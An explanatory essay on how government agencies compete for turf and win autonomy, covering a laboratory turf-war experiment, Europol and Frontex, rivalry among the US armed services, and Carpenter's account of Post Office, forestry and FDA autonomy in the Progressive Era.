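In 2013 Herrera and colleagues had 192 people play the game at Columbia University. Each person played 60 rounds, was matched anonymously and at random with another player in every round, and was paid for one round picked at random. The instructions used neutral wording. The partner's productivity was always 0.95, while the originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The prize made up 15, 50, 80 or 95 percent of the total reward, for twelve combinations in all. To keep the game simple, the experimenters divided the prize in proportion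 to each party's chance of winning it.

The model predicted a turf war only when an originator of middling productivity faced the largest prize. Originators in that position kept the project 84 percent of the time. With smaller prizes, the same type of originator kept it at most 8 percent of the time, and the least and most productive originators kept it at most 9 percent of the time whatever the prize. In the turf wars, pairs earned 31 percent of the highest possible joint payoff, compared with 89 percent where the model predicted that both would share and work. Removing the competition would not have helped, because most people did not work when the prize was only 15 percent of the reward.

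The participants had no agency careers to protect, no common mission, and no lasting relationship with their partners. So people can guard a project without any of these if the rewards favour whoever gets the credit. The reward can be a promotion, press attention, or a budget that follows arrest counts. The experimenters set the rewards, so we can't infer from the result how often agencies face one this large. Nearly everyone still shared at 80 percent of the reward, and the 84 percent figure comes from a single combination.

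An overseer who wants agencies to cooperate could reward the winner less and the joint result more. This is difficult in practice because the press and the public assign much of the credit afterwards. Ozerturk and Yildirim (2025) find in *Who gets the credit?* that such credit also distorts effort within a team. More able members get too much credit when teammates' efforts do little to help one another, and too little when those efforts help a lot.

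### Police and border guards in Europe

Europol and Frontex, two European Union agencies, can do little without national authorities and cannot compel them to cooperate. Europol, which dates from 1995, collects and analyses information about serious cross-border crime. Frontex, set up in 2004, coordinates joint operations at the Union's external borders. National police forces withheld information from Europol for years, but border authorities readily sent people and equipment to Frontex operations.

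In *Friend or Foe?*, Busuioc attributes the difference to organizational reputation, meaning what outside audiences believe about an agency's particular abilities and duties. Drawing on documents and 21 interviews, she argues that agencies cooperate when it helps them do their central work and does not threaten their claim to a unique role. A national police force earns its reputation by solving crimes at home. If it gives Europol a list of names and telephone numbers, Europol may solve the case and take the credit. One interviewee said that the hero in law enforcement is "the guy who solves the case". Europol tried to win the police over by publicizing its own successes, which may have confirmed their fear that it was a competitor.

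Border authorities depended on one another much more. Most of the Union's members had removed the checks between them, so people who crossed the Greek border without permission could later apply for asylum in Sweden or Germany. Authorities far from Greece therefore also gained from better control there. The host country led each Frontex operation and other national forces supplied the additional guards, so Frontex could not take the credit. Border control also rarely produced a case for anyone to solve. In the model's terms, cooperation at the border offered a large common benefit and only a small prize.

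The police had other reasons for caution, such as fear of exposing undercover operations or complicating simple cases. Many accounts of their jealousy also came from Europol staff, who had an interest in blaming them. Busuioc's best answer to these objections is a comparison within border control. When the EU considered giving Frontex its own border guards, national officials who had been content to work with it objected that it might take over. Their field of work had not changed, but Frontex would have become a rival. EU law has provided Frontex with its own officers since 2019, so researchers can now check whether cooperation declined as she predicted.

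### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau argued against giving each task to only one agency, as an overseer might do to prevent turf wars, in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He began with a flight on which the rudder failed and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. An airliner is reliable because it has more parts than it needs when everything works, and Landau thought the same of government. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that nobody could detect an error in an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts".

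Suppose one agency misses a danger 10 percent of the time. If a second agency is just as good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both miss the danger only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. The marshals provided this kind of backup when they caught Alphonse Persico, a reputed Mafia boss who had evaded arrest for seven years despite being on the FBI's ten most wanted list.

Agencies, unlike spare parts in an aircraft, can change their conduct when they know they have a backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) criticizes earlier work for leaving this out. Each agency may do less because it expects the other to do the job. If carelessness led each to miss the danger 35 percent of the time, both would miss it about 12 percent of the time (0.35 × 0.35), which is worse than one careful agency on its own. They can also interfere with each other, as in the case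 of the Geneva robbery suspect, or do the same work twice. Marshals and Treasury agents pursuing the same person generally investigated separately and made contact only after a lead had succeeded.

Overlap also reveals few errors if the agencies hide their information from each other. From the early 1980s the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration kept separate drug intelligence files, and neither wanted the other "roaming" in its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Law Enforcement Bastions Slowly Settle Turf Wars*. In late 1993 Louis Freeh, who headed both the FBI and a new coordinating office, asked how long it would take to draft a plan for combining the files. The agencies estimated up to two years. He gave them eight weeks and threatened to impose his own solution. Their technical staff produced a design before the deadline.

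## Rivalry between the US armed services

The US armed services have been dividing up work and quarrelling over the division for about a century. They have done so when money was scarce and when it was plentiful, and under defense secretaries who left them alone and some who intervened. Their history is therefore a good test of whether agencies fight for money, missions or independence.

In Washington, quarrels between the services are called "roles and missions". The phrase refers to the functions assigned to each service (Kurtz and Crerar, *Military Roles and Missions*, 2009). It also covers arguments about duplicated effort and about which service has the "right" to buy and operate a weapon.

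### The 1947 Act and Key West

The National Security Act of 1947 turned the Army's air forces into a separate service and placed a secretary of defense above the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army lost pilots, bases and the money that went with them. An agency trying to maximize its budget would have resisted, but according to Byron (1983), in *Reorganization of U.S. Armed Forces*, the Army was willing to give up its "factional" air corps. This fits Wilson's view that a branch with its own idea of the job makes an agency harder to run. The airmen had also been running most of their own affairs since 1942, so the Army had less control over them left to lose than its budget would suggest.

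The Marine Corps wanted a guarantee of its existence. President Truman planned to list each service's functions in an executive order, which a president can change at any time, and the Marines distrusted the Army's intentions. They asked Congress to decide the matter itself rather than leave it to "departmental legerdemain". Congress agreed and wrote the services' combat functions into the Act. This gave the Marines no money but made the Corps much harder to abolish.

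Truman issued an order anyway, and it did not match the Act. It divided warfare into land, sea and air, which the Navy saw as a threat to its aircraft, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Look at Roles and Missions* recounts. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, took the service chiefs to Key West, Florida, for four days in March 1948 to settle the matter. According to Wolf (1987), in *The United States Air Force*, a collection of the main agreements, the chiefs had disagreed about whether carrier aircraft should take part in strategic bombing, meaning long-range attacks on an enemy's homeland, and about whether the Army or the Air Force should run ground-based air defense. Forrestal opened the meeting with rulings that favored the Air Force on bombing but let the Navy keep its aircraft, and the chiefs worked out the rest.

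| Task | Service with primary responsibility | What other services kept |
|---|---|---|
| Combat on land | Army | The Marines kept amphibious landings |
| Combat at sea | Navy | The Air Force could help to attack shipping, hunt submarines and lay mines |
| Strategic bombing | Air Force | The Navy kept its aircraft and could contribute |
| Defense of the country against air attack | Air Force | The Army kept anti-aircraft guns |
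| Air support and transport for ground troops | Air Force | The Army kept some aircraft of its own |

Under the agreement, a service could also use its primary functions to justify ships, planes and troops. Helping with another service's task was a "collateral" function, which could strengthen the case for forces the service already needed but could not justify additional ones. A service that wanted the largest budget would therefore have fought for strategic bombing as hard as one that cared about bombing for its own sake, so we can't tell from Key West whether the services wanted the budget or the bombing role itself. The Marines' request to Congress is better evidence, because it protected their independence and brought in no money.

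### The bomber and the carrier

The chiefs used a large aircraft carrier as an example of how the agreement would work. Naval needs alone might not justify such a ship, but its contribution to strategic bombing might make it worth building. In April 1949 the Navy began building one, the *United States*. Five days later Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, cancelled it to save money and left the Air Force's B-36 intercontinental bomber untouched.

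The secretary of the Navy resigned. Admirals argued before the House Armed Services Committee that the B-36 was too vulnerable to do its job and that the country was relying too heavily on atomic bombing. The administration then dismissed the chief of naval operations, who had sided with them.

Part of this revolt was about money, because budgets were shrinking and any dollar spent on the B-36 was unavailable to the Navy. But money does not explain why the admirals fought so much harder for this ship than for other things they were losing. Naval aviators had come out of the Second World War as the Navy's dominant group, and the carrier was central to what Halperin would later call the Navy's essence. The aviators feared that without a ship large enough to launch atomic bombers, carrier aviation would have no part in the next war.

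The committee found that Johnson had acted within the law, but it worried that he had encroached on Congress's constitutional power to maintain a navy. In August 1949, before the admirals testified, Congress had already prohibited any transfer or abolition of the combat functions it had assigned two years earlier. Although the Navy lost the dispute, all the services gained legal protection for their turf from it. Kurtz and Crerar see roles-and-missions disputes mainly as a contest between the president and Congress. If they are right, the fighting comes partly from the services' own aims and partly from having two overseers, since a service that loses in the Pentagon can appeal to a congressional committee with its own reasons to intervene.

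### Planes for helicopters

After 1947 the Army began to acquire another air fleet. It wanted light aircraft to watch the enemy and carry messages, and the Air Force wanted to limit it to those uses. In 1951 the civilian heads of the two services agreed that the Army would not duplicate the Air Force's close air support (attacks on enemy troops near friendly ones). A second agreement in 1952 restored a weight limit on Army aircraft. In 1956 the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, repeated the ban on close air support and restricted the Army's planes to observation and liaison within 100 miles of the front, but the Army's fleet kept growing.

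The two services made a more durable bargain on 6 April 1966. Both were flying supplies to remote camps in Vietnam. The Air Force wanted to put the Army's Caribou transport planes under its central system for allocating flights, and the Army wanted to use armed helicopters without disputes over its right to do so. After a series of meetings, the two chiefs of staff, Harold Johnson and John McConnell, agreed that the Army would hand over its Caribou and Buffalo transports and give up all claims to future planes of that kind. In return, the Air Force gave up its claims to helicopters that carry, supply or provide fire support for Army troops, although it kept some for rescue and special operations. It also promised to consult the Army before changing the number of transports or replacing them.

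The two chiefs chose these terms themselves, so the exchange is better evidence of what they valued than a ruling by a defense secretary could be. The Army gave up aircraft it owned in return for a promise about helicopters it was already flying. The desire for turf explains this trade well, since each service got a field in which the other had almost no claim. The Army also gained autonomy, because a ground commander with his own helicopters doesn't have to ask another service for them.

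But we can't rule out money as a motive. By 1983, according to Byron, the Army had about 9,000 aircraft and the Air Force about 7,000, so the promise proved valuable. Each service also gave up less than it seems. Wolf points out that the Air Force got undisputed control of a role it was already supposed to have, and in return recognized that the Army had taken over armed helicopters.

### Less money and more freedom

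Halperin claimed, and Wilson agreed, that the services preferred a smaller budget with more freedom to a larger one with close supervision. Before Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961, each service had a ceiling on money and manpower but largely decided for itself how to use them. McNamara spent more, but the chiefs resented him for taking away many of these decisions and for having civilian analysts group weapons by purpose, compare them across the services and look for duplication.

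Melvin Laird, who became defense secretary in 1969, gave the services financial limits and broad guidance, then let them draw up their own budgets for his staff to review (Brookings, 2021). Budgets fell as American troops left Vietnam, yet the service chiefs got on better with Laird than they had with McNamara.

However, the services never had to choose between money and freedom. McNamara did not offer them more freedom for less money, and Laird's budgets fell because the war was ending. The chiefs' preference for Laird therefore does not show how much money they would have given up to have him. His reform would also have appealed to most secretaries for a simpler reason, which is that they would not want to make every budget decision themselves.

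Even if the chiefs preferred Laird's terms, they may have been thinking about money. McNamara refused to put the B-70 bomber into production and pressed the Air Force and Navy to share a fighter. A billion dollars for aircraft someone else had chosen was worth less to a service than a billion for aircraft it had chosen itself. The chiefs may have reasoned like the agency that would rather control 90 percent of 100 than half of 150.

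Enthoven and Rowen (1961), in *Defense Planning and Organization*, write that the amount of money a service got was closely tied to its use. They compare a service to a college student who lives on an allowance and asks his father for extras, such as law books one day and a car the next. What he gets depends on what he asks for and how he spent the last sum. A service in this position can't just maximize its budget and decide later what to buy, so its requests reflect both what it wants and what it thinks it can sell. Enthoven later ran McNamara's analysis office. The people he and Rowen thank for comments include Niskanen, whose budget model appeared seven years after the essay.

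### Neglected tasks

A service that protects its core mission may neglect other duties. The Air Force has been responsible for close air support since 1947, but until the early 1960s its main concern was strategic bombing. Wolf recounts that it favoured multi-role fighters and atomic operations and let its ability to attack ground targets decline. The Army filled the gap with armed helicopters, which by the mid-1970s provided much of the support its troops needed.

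The Army was still officially barred from providing close air support, so its manuals distinguished its own "organic" air support from the Air Force's close air support. When Congress asked about duplication in 1975, the two services replied with a joint letter explaining the difference. In 1993 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended making close air support a primary function of every service. The defense secretary approved, but nobody changed the directive. Sixteen years later, according to Kurtz and Crerar, official doctrine still recorded that the Army did not consider its attack helicopters a close air support system.

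In the 1970s the Air Force bought the A-10, a plane designed for close air support. It has since tried repeatedly to retire the plane, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA* reports that Congress ordered the service to keep 102. These attempts are weak evidence of neglect, because a slow plane may not survive modern air defenses and other aircraft can do some of its work. The decline in the 1950s is stronger evidence, because the Air Force then had no adequate replacement and American troops had just fought a ground war in Korea.

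The Navy's early reluctance over Polaris, a nuclear missile launched from submerged submarines, is more surprising. Its admirals had revolted in 1949 over their share of strategic bombing, but many hesitated a few years later when missiles gave them a chance at a share. According to Harvey Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972), they feared the programme would take money from the rest of the fleet. Their hesitation suggests that in 1949 they had been defending the carrier more than the nuclear mission. But a budget maximizer might also have hesitated if it expected to pay for the missile out of its existing funds.

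In this case the delay was short. Arleigh Burke, who became chief of naval operations in 1955, backed the missile, and a special office developed it outside the Navy's usual bureaus. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960. But missiles did not become part of the Navy's core work. In 1983 Byron, a submarine officer, still called them an "alien mission" because they competed with war at sea for a naval chief's attention.

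### Rivalry or unification

By the late 1950s many people blamed such problems on having separate services. President Eisenhower complained that the laws governing defense made most of the rivalry inevitable. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, wanted to move towards a single service, starting by merging the Army and Air Force. Critics argued that the country should have divided its forces by purpose rather than by how they travelled, and that it paid for duplicate weapons because it had not.

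Enthoven and Rowen argued for rivalry. Nobody can know at the start of a research project which design will work, so they thought it worth paying for more than one. The Navy's Sidewinder missile, for instance, developed remarkably well in competition with the Air Force's Falcon. Separate services also look for gaps they could fill. Losing money to another service was a more immediate danger to officers than the Soviet threat, which often seemed distant and hypothetical.

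Rival services also criticize one another with an expertise that few outsiders have. Enthoven and Rowen thought the B-36 hearings had been useful, whatever the admirals' motives, because they exposed the weaknesses of both the bomber and the carrier. Vested interests could even protect the country from fashions in strategy. When Washington relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, the parts of the services that prepared for smaller wars resisted the cuts, and the country would have been weaker without those forces.

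Enthoven and Rowen also listed the harms of this rivalry. Staff officers spent their time preparing debating points, and each service underestimated the cost of its weapons and exaggerated their performance. Secrecy made these claims hard to check. By the time the essay was published, they had come to think they had understated the harm.

The benefits they described depend on services competing to do the same job and on someone who can compare the results. The services often avoid both. The 1966 agreement ended competition over transport planes and helicopters, much as two firms might divide a market. Szafranski (1996) observes in *Interservice Rivalry in Action* that services can also trade support for each other's programmes. When money is short, they may instead oppose each other's programmes. He quotes an admiral who compared the contest to a "demolition derby", in which a service gets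 its own programme approved by persuading others to cancel a rival's.

CNAS's *Interservice rivalries* (2020) proposes that the defense secretary set the services a real operational problem and give more money to whichever solves it best. This would reward better ideas more than attacks on rivals, but the secretary would need analysts who can judge the answers without relying on the services.

Byron preferred to reorganize the services around three missions: war on land, war at sea and nuclear deterrence. The Army would control the aircraft that give its troops close air support, instead of relying on a service with other priorities. But under any division, some tasks fit more than one mission. Under his plan, the submarines that carry nuclear missiles and those that hunt ships would belong to different services.

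### The Goldwater-Nichols Act and its effects

Congress chose a milder remedy in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Until then the service chiefs had advised the president as a committee, which tended to produce compromises that every service could accept. The Act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs alone the principal military adviser. It also gave more authority to the commanders who direct forces from all the services in one region or for one purpose, and left the services to recruit, train and equip those forces.

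The Act also gave ambitious officers a personal reason to work with the other services, by changing what they needed for promotion. Previously, an officer who took a joint post, working alongside other services, was out of sight of the superiors who decided on promotions and might have to argue against those superiors' interests. Under the Act, an officer normally had to serve in a joint post before becoming a general or admiral. The services also had to promote officers from the chairman's staff at least as often as those from their own headquarters.

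The division of functions among the services hardly changed. Congress kept its restriction on moving them, except during actual or imminent hostilities, but required the chairman to review them every three years. The first review proposed numerous changes, and the Pentagon adopted none. Powell conducted the second, and his recommendation on close air support had no effect.

A generation later, Zimmerman, Jackson and colleagues studied the Act's results for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, using documents, interviews and workshops. *Movement and Maneuver* (2019) concluded that the services were still the most powerful organizations in national defense, but that their lead over the secretary's office, the joint commanders and the chairman's staff had shrunk. Each service kept a distinct personality, which changed slowly. The Act had given officers a reason to take joint posts, but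 most services still valued mid-level joint posts less than time in their own ranks. According to Tara Copp's summary of the study, the Navy valued joint posts less than the Army did but wanted to keep command of US forces in the Pacific.

Zimmerman and colleagues also found that competition for money had become less zero-sum, partly because Congress provided so much extra funding for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But the services kept competing over missions and their place in future wars. If they had wanted only money, the rivalry should have eased more than it did.

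The study's best example is the Marines. In late 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told them to work more closely with Special Operations Command, the joint headquarters leading the war on terrorism. Doing so might have brought them significant resources, but they spent most of the next four years arguing against a special operations command of their own. Such a unit would have worked for another headquarters and taken some of their best people, so autonomy explains their resistance better than budget maximization does. This is better evidence than the McNamara years because the Marines were resisting a specific proposal that could have brought them money.

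The Air Force similarly rejected drones for years before it embraced them. But interviews and documents can be interpreted in different ways, and the study does not count how often services accepted new work without complaint.

### Space, air defense and cyber

In December 2019 Congress created the Space Force, mostly out of Air Force units. The Air Force had dominated military space programmes since 1961, and when members of Congress proposed a separate service in 2017, Air Force leaders opposed it, saying it would add cost and complexity. The Army had been more willing to give up its airmen in 1947. Air Force leaders may have resisted more because they considered space part of their core work, although the cost of a new headquarters was also a real objection.

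Independence has not guaranteed the Space Force money. Novelly (2026) reports in *Space Force faces budget uncertainty as leader plans exit next month* that the service's main budget priorities faced cuts in July 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Army looking to expand its new space operations branch amid increasing demand* that the Army wants to expand its own Space Operations Branch. This resembles the growth of Army aviation after 1947, but increasing demand for space capabilities could explain it even if the Army has no wish to compete with the Space Force.

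Ground-based air defense, one of the questions that divided the chiefs before Key West, is also at issue again. *Air Force Creates New Role for Aerial Base Defense* (Association of Defense Communities, 2026) reports that the Air Force is training its own specialists to protect bases from missiles and drones. The Army has traditionally done this work, but recent attacks are enough to explain the move, whether or not the Air Force also wants the Army's turf.

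A separate Cyber Force would require the existing services to give up cyber specialists. Some members of Congress support the proposal, and Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, reports an estimate that setting up the force would take at least a year. A service that wants the largest possible budget would probably fight to keep its specialists, while one that considers them marginal to its mission would probably let them go, unless it feared having to depend on the new force for help.

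## Reputation: how agencies won autonomy in the Progressive Era

The armed services had laws that protected their roles, and they could appeal to Congress against a defense secretary. Most civilian agencies in the United States around 1900 were weaker. The party in power gave many of their jobs to its supporters, and congressional committees controlled their spending in detail. Yet during the Progressive Era, the decades of reform before and during the First World War, a few agencies obtained laws that congressional leaders had opposed. Daniel Carpenter attributes their success to their reputations.

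### What a reputation consists of

In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define an organizational reputation as what a network of audiences believes about an organization's abilities, aims, past conduct and purpose. An audience is any group whose beliefs about an agency affect the agency, such as legislators, firms, patients, scientists or the press.

In a 2010 book on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Carpenter divided reputation into four dimensions. In *Drug Kingpin*, his review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, former FDA official Henry Miller lists the questions that belong to each dimension. The last column of the table applies them to the restaurant inspectorate.

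| Dimension | What audiences ask | What they might ask about the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Did the agency get it right? | Do fewer diners fall ill? |
| Technical skill | Does it have the knowledge and methods to get it right? | Can its inspectors recognize a dangerous kitchen? |
| Procedure | Does it follow the accepted rules? | Did the owner get the notice that the code requires? |
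| Morality | Does it show compassion and resist improper influence? | Do inspectors treat owners decently and refuse bribes? |

These dimensions can conflict. Suppose twenty people fall ill after a banquet and the inspectorate suspects the kitchen, which is due to serve a wedding the next day. The code gives the owner two days to respond before a closure. The inspectors would break the rules by closing the kitchen at once, but if they follow the procedure and wait, the wedding guests may be poisoned.

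The FDA faced a conflict between its reputation for technical skill and its reputation for morality when David Graham, one of its epidemiologists, publicly contradicted its policy on drug safety. Miller thought that letting him do so damaged the agency's reputation, and presumed that its managers tolerated it because some members of Congress regarded Graham as a whistleblower. Silencing him would have made the FDA's scientific position look more united, but might also have looked like an attempt to hide dangers from the public.

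### Autonomy as deference

Wilson used "autonomy" to mean freedom from rivals and outside interference. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, uses the word more narrowly, for cases in which an agency does what its officials want and politicians and organized interests defer to it, even though they would have preferred a different action or none.

This is a stricter standard than discretion. Suppose the city council wants inspectors to visit each restaurant once a year, and the inspectorate wants four visits. If the law leaves the number to the inspectorate, it has discretion, but it lacks autonomy if the council would cut the inspectorate's budget after a second visit. It has autonomy if it makes four visits and the council still prefers one but decides that stopping it would cause too much trouble.

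Carpenter's theory has three conditions for this kind of autonomy. Officials must want something that politicians don't already want, be able to carry it out, and have a reputation that rests on many different groups. The first two resemble the independent goals and capacity in Caughey and colleagues' definition of autonomy.

Many historians trace officials' distinct preferences to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace party appointments with hiring by merit. Carpenter thinks the Act was not enough. Presidents still chose the departments' leaders, courts and detailed laws still limited what agencies could do, and the government did not fully enforce the Act until sometime between 1908 and 1920. He found that only some agencies developed a shared view of their purpose, often because they recruited through their own networks.

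In his account, capacity matters because publicity alone can't sustain a reputation. Officials usually began with a small experiment and made its results visible. The people who benefited then defended it, and officials used their support to ask for a larger programme. The agency also had to offer something that politicians could not easily get elsewhere, because otherwise they had no need to defer to it.

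The agency's supporters also had to be diverse. Suppose the majority party holds 55 seats in a legislature of 100, and its leader opposes an agency's plan. If the plan's supporters have influence only in the minority party's 45 districts, the leader can ignore them. If they also have influence in six of his own party's districts, and those six members join the minority, the plan passes by 51 votes to 49. He could try to win the six back, but one may fear the local women's club, another the ranchers and a third the doctors, so no single concession will satisfy them all. He may prefer to let the plan through rather than divide his party and lose anyway.

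An agency with only one group of supporters is in a weaker position, because politicians can deal with that group directly and the group can tell the agency what to do.

### The Post Office

In the 1880s the Post Office was unlikely to win autonomy. It had more patronage jobs than all other government departments combined and ran million-dollar deficits every year, according to a history of rural delivery by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Farm families had to collect their mail from a local postmaster, often a shopkeeper who owed his job to his political party.

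John Wanamaker, a department store owner who became postmaster general in 1889, wanted carriers to bring the mail to rural residents. The House gave him $10,000 for trials in 1891 and 1892, which suggested that the service could pay for itself. He encouraged communities to petition Congress for it and then asked for $6 million, which Congress refused.

In 1893, on the initiative of Representative Thomas Watson of Georgia, Congress provided $10,000 to test mail delivery to farms. According to *Rural delivery*, a history by the letter carriers' union NALC, the next postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, did not pursue the experiment, saying he needed at least $20 million. His successor, William L. Wilson, agreed to try it after Congress raised the sum to $40,000, and carriers began serving five routes in his home state of West Virginia on 1 October 1896.

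August Machen, who ran free delivery, announced with a colleague in 1898 that any community wanting a route must first petition for one. Many communities did, and the programme grew rapidly. In 1901 the department set a rule for closing small post offices that the new routes had made unnecessary, even though this abolished jobs that members of Congress had used to reward their supporters.

The department's next large programme was postal savings. After the banking panic of 1907, officials argued that post office savings accounts would encourage poorer people to save, including European immigrants who distrusted private banks. Bankers' associations tried to limit the department's discretion, but welfare reformers, journalists and farmers' organizations helped it resist them. Congress passed the Postal Savings Act in 1910, and nearly every post office that sold money orders began to take deposits.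 In 1912 Congress let the postmaster general set prices for a new parcel service, which soon took business from private carriers.

The department's reputation was partly moral. Since the 1870s its officials, led by Anthony Comstock, had kept pornography and later lottery advertising out of the mail, with the support of temperance campaigners, doctors opposed to abortion and anti-vice societies. After 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn Comstock's powers against their political opponents, and postal officials refused. Their refusal is better evidence of autonomy in Carpenter's sense than the new services are, because we know what the politicians wanted and that they did not get it.

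Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) describes Carpenter's innovators as mid-level bureau chiefs who often succeeded despite indifference or opposition in Congress. Machen fits this description, but Wanamaker was a political appointee who had raised money for the 1888 Republican campaign, and his larger proposal failed.

### Forests, food and drugs

The Department of Agriculture employed the government's leading foresters, but the national forest reserves belonged to the Interior Department. Gifford Pinchot, Agriculture's chief forester, wanted to take over the reserves, restrict grazing and charge people who used them. The Republican Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, denounced the plan and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". His party also stood to lose thousands of patronage jobs in Interior's land office.

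Pinchot first built support outside Congress. He drew on friends in scientific and professional circles and publicized his bureau's work until much of the press believed that nobody else knew as much about forestry. He then brought together women's clubs, conservation societies, western ranchers' organizations and a national business association, which had little else in common. Some important members of the House Public Lands Committee who had sided with Cannon two years earlier changed their minds, and Congress approved the transfer in 1905. Pinchot soon charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees the law did not mention. Angry politicians complained that he was legislating and that his "publicity machine" mailed out more than nine million circulars a year.

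Harvey Wiley, who headed the department's Bureau of Chemistry, campaigned for twenty years for a national law against adulterated food and medicines. Congress voted his bill down in the late 1890s and early 1900s. He and his staff sent members of Congress data from their studies and lectured around the country, and by 1905 Wiley was famous. More than a hundred organizations supported him, including the American Medical Association, the Grange (a farmers' organization), temperance campaigners, state officials and many of the women's clubs that had supported Pinchot.

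Wiley's staff wrote the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which put his bureau in charge of enforcing it and laid the foundation for the FDA. Whittington and Carpenter (2003), in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, add that he then prosecuted whiskey firms in Cannon's district, and neither Congress nor the courts stopped him.

Both men also had help from outside their bureaus. Roosevelt supported the forest transfer, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a scandal about meat-packing a few months before Congress passed the food and drug law. This outside help makes it harder to say how much of either victory came from reputation.

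### Why the Interior Department failed

Interior seemed better equipped for autonomy than either of the other departments. It managed vast public lands and, under an 1879 law, distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans. People of every class and in every state benefited from its programmes.

But it did not turn these beneficiaries into supporters. In pension policy it did what Republicans in Congress and the main veterans' organization wanted, and Congress ignored its proposal to centralize the system. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave it another chance, with more than $100 million to spend largely as it chose on irrigating dry land in the West. The programme began with legal freedom and broad political support, as Ellison's account of the Reclamation Service shows. Within about a decade, according to Carpenter, the service had squandered its money, so Congress imposed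 outside review and tight control over its spending, removing much of the discretion that legal authority and money had given it.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, was more independent of party politics than an ordinary department, but it also failed to develop policies of its own. In 1913 Congress ordered it to value the railways' assets and doubled its size for the purpose. Politicians expected the work to take ten years, but twenty years later the commission had produced only crude estimates. In 1920 Congress also told it to plan railway mergers, and every year from 1926 to 1928 the commission asked to be relieved of the task. Like Wilson's agencies, it tried to give a task away, but it seems to have done so mainly because it could not do the work.

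Carpenter compared the Post Office, Agriculture and Interior because all three were at least a generation old by 1900 and kept their main functions throughout the period. The comparison weakens several simpler explanations:

- Size does not explain the difference, because the Post Office was enormous and Agriculture was among the smallest departments.
- Scientific expertise does not explain it either, because Agriculture led the government in science while postal officials had few scientific or professional credentials.
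- Rural support should have helped Interior, which had strong ties to the West and to country districts.

Three departments are still too few to isolate a cause. Carpenter also collected more than 50,000 pages of original documents and data on more than 7,000 civil servants. Data on who worked in a department, how it recruited them and how long they stayed help assess whether its officials had the capacity, and perhaps the shared outlook, that his theory requires. But his definition of autonomy depends on whether Congress would have acted differently without the agency's campaign, which personnel data can't establish.

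Reputation is also hard to measure. If we call an agency's reputation strong because Congress deferred to it, the theory can never be wrong. Wiley's fame avoids this problem because it came before his law, as did the press's high opinion of Pinchot's bureau. But a fair test would also count failed campaigns, since other bureau chiefs may have lectured and lobbied just as hard without success.

### Did Congress want the same things?

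Suppose the restaurant inspectorate makes four visits a year and the council does nothing about it. The council may be deferring to the inspectorate. But it may also have wanted four visits all along, or the inspectorate may have wanted six and settled on four because it knew the council would punish a fifth. In the last two cases, the council is in control and doesn't intervene because it is already getting what it wants. For this reason, some political scientists argue that Congress dominates American agencies even when it seems to neglect them.

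Rural delivery is their best case from this period. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald found that in competitive districts, Republicans received eleven times as many routes as Democrats. Most of the expansion took place from 1897 on, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. A member of Congress could take credit for a new route, and the petition rule let him blame the department if a community did not get one. Earlier, Congress had also offered postmasters general money for trials they were reluctant to hold.

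In *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter replies to Kernell that the department helped prompt the petitions from the countryside, because Wanamaker's appeal had started them in 1891 and their number surged only after the department's call in 1898. He attributes Bissell's refusal to run a trial to the small sum that Congress offered. The timing of the petitions supports Carpenter's argument, but his explanation of the refusal helps it less, because a department that declined to run a trial with the money it had was not leading Congress, whatever its reason.

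Whittington and Carpenter offer another answer to the figures on routes. The Post Office had the authority to place routes, and the Republican presidents William McKinley and Theodore Roosevelt wanted to protect their party's majority as much as its members in Congress did. The partisan pattern is therefore as consistent with presidential control as with congressional control. This is a good reply to the claim that Congress was in charge, but it does not support the claim that postal officials were autonomous, because they were still serving a politician if they placed routes where a Republican president needed votes.

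The programme may also have changed what members of Congress wanted. *Delivering the Vote* (2016), a statistical study of rural delivery, found that the service moved representatives closer to the views of rural constituents, for example by increasing their support for temperance and limits on immigration. It also found that communities with more routes spread their votes among more parties. So a politician's position after the programme began is an unreliable guide to what he would have wanted without it.

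Whittington and Carpenter propose a counterfactual test to separate autonomy from control. The executive branch has power if an official did something that Congress had not prompted, and without that action a policy change would not have happened, or would have come at another time or in another form. They apply the test to the forest transfer and the food and drug law, and conclude that probably neither would have passed without Pinchot and Wiley. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but Congress had already rejected similar proposals, and the two men built the coalitions that changed the result.

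Farm education provides more direct evidence of what Congress wanted beforehand. From 1908 to 1913, members repeatedly backed bills for "farmers' institutes", lectures which farmers would travel to agricultural colleges to attend. The Department of Agriculture preferred to send agents to live and work among farmers. Seaman Knapp, who had developed this system for the department in the South, persuaded Asbury Lever, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, that it was better. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 adopted it, and the department then drove the institutes out of existence.

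This passes the counterfactual test but not Carpenter's stricter definition. Lever called himself Knapp's "devoted disciple", which suggests that he now wanted what the department wanted, rather than deferring to it against his own preference. The forest transfer has the same problem. Cannon clearly opposed it, but he was one member of the House, and Pinchot may have convinced the members who outvoted him. Persuading a legislature is a form of power, but it differs from making it accept something it still dislikes.

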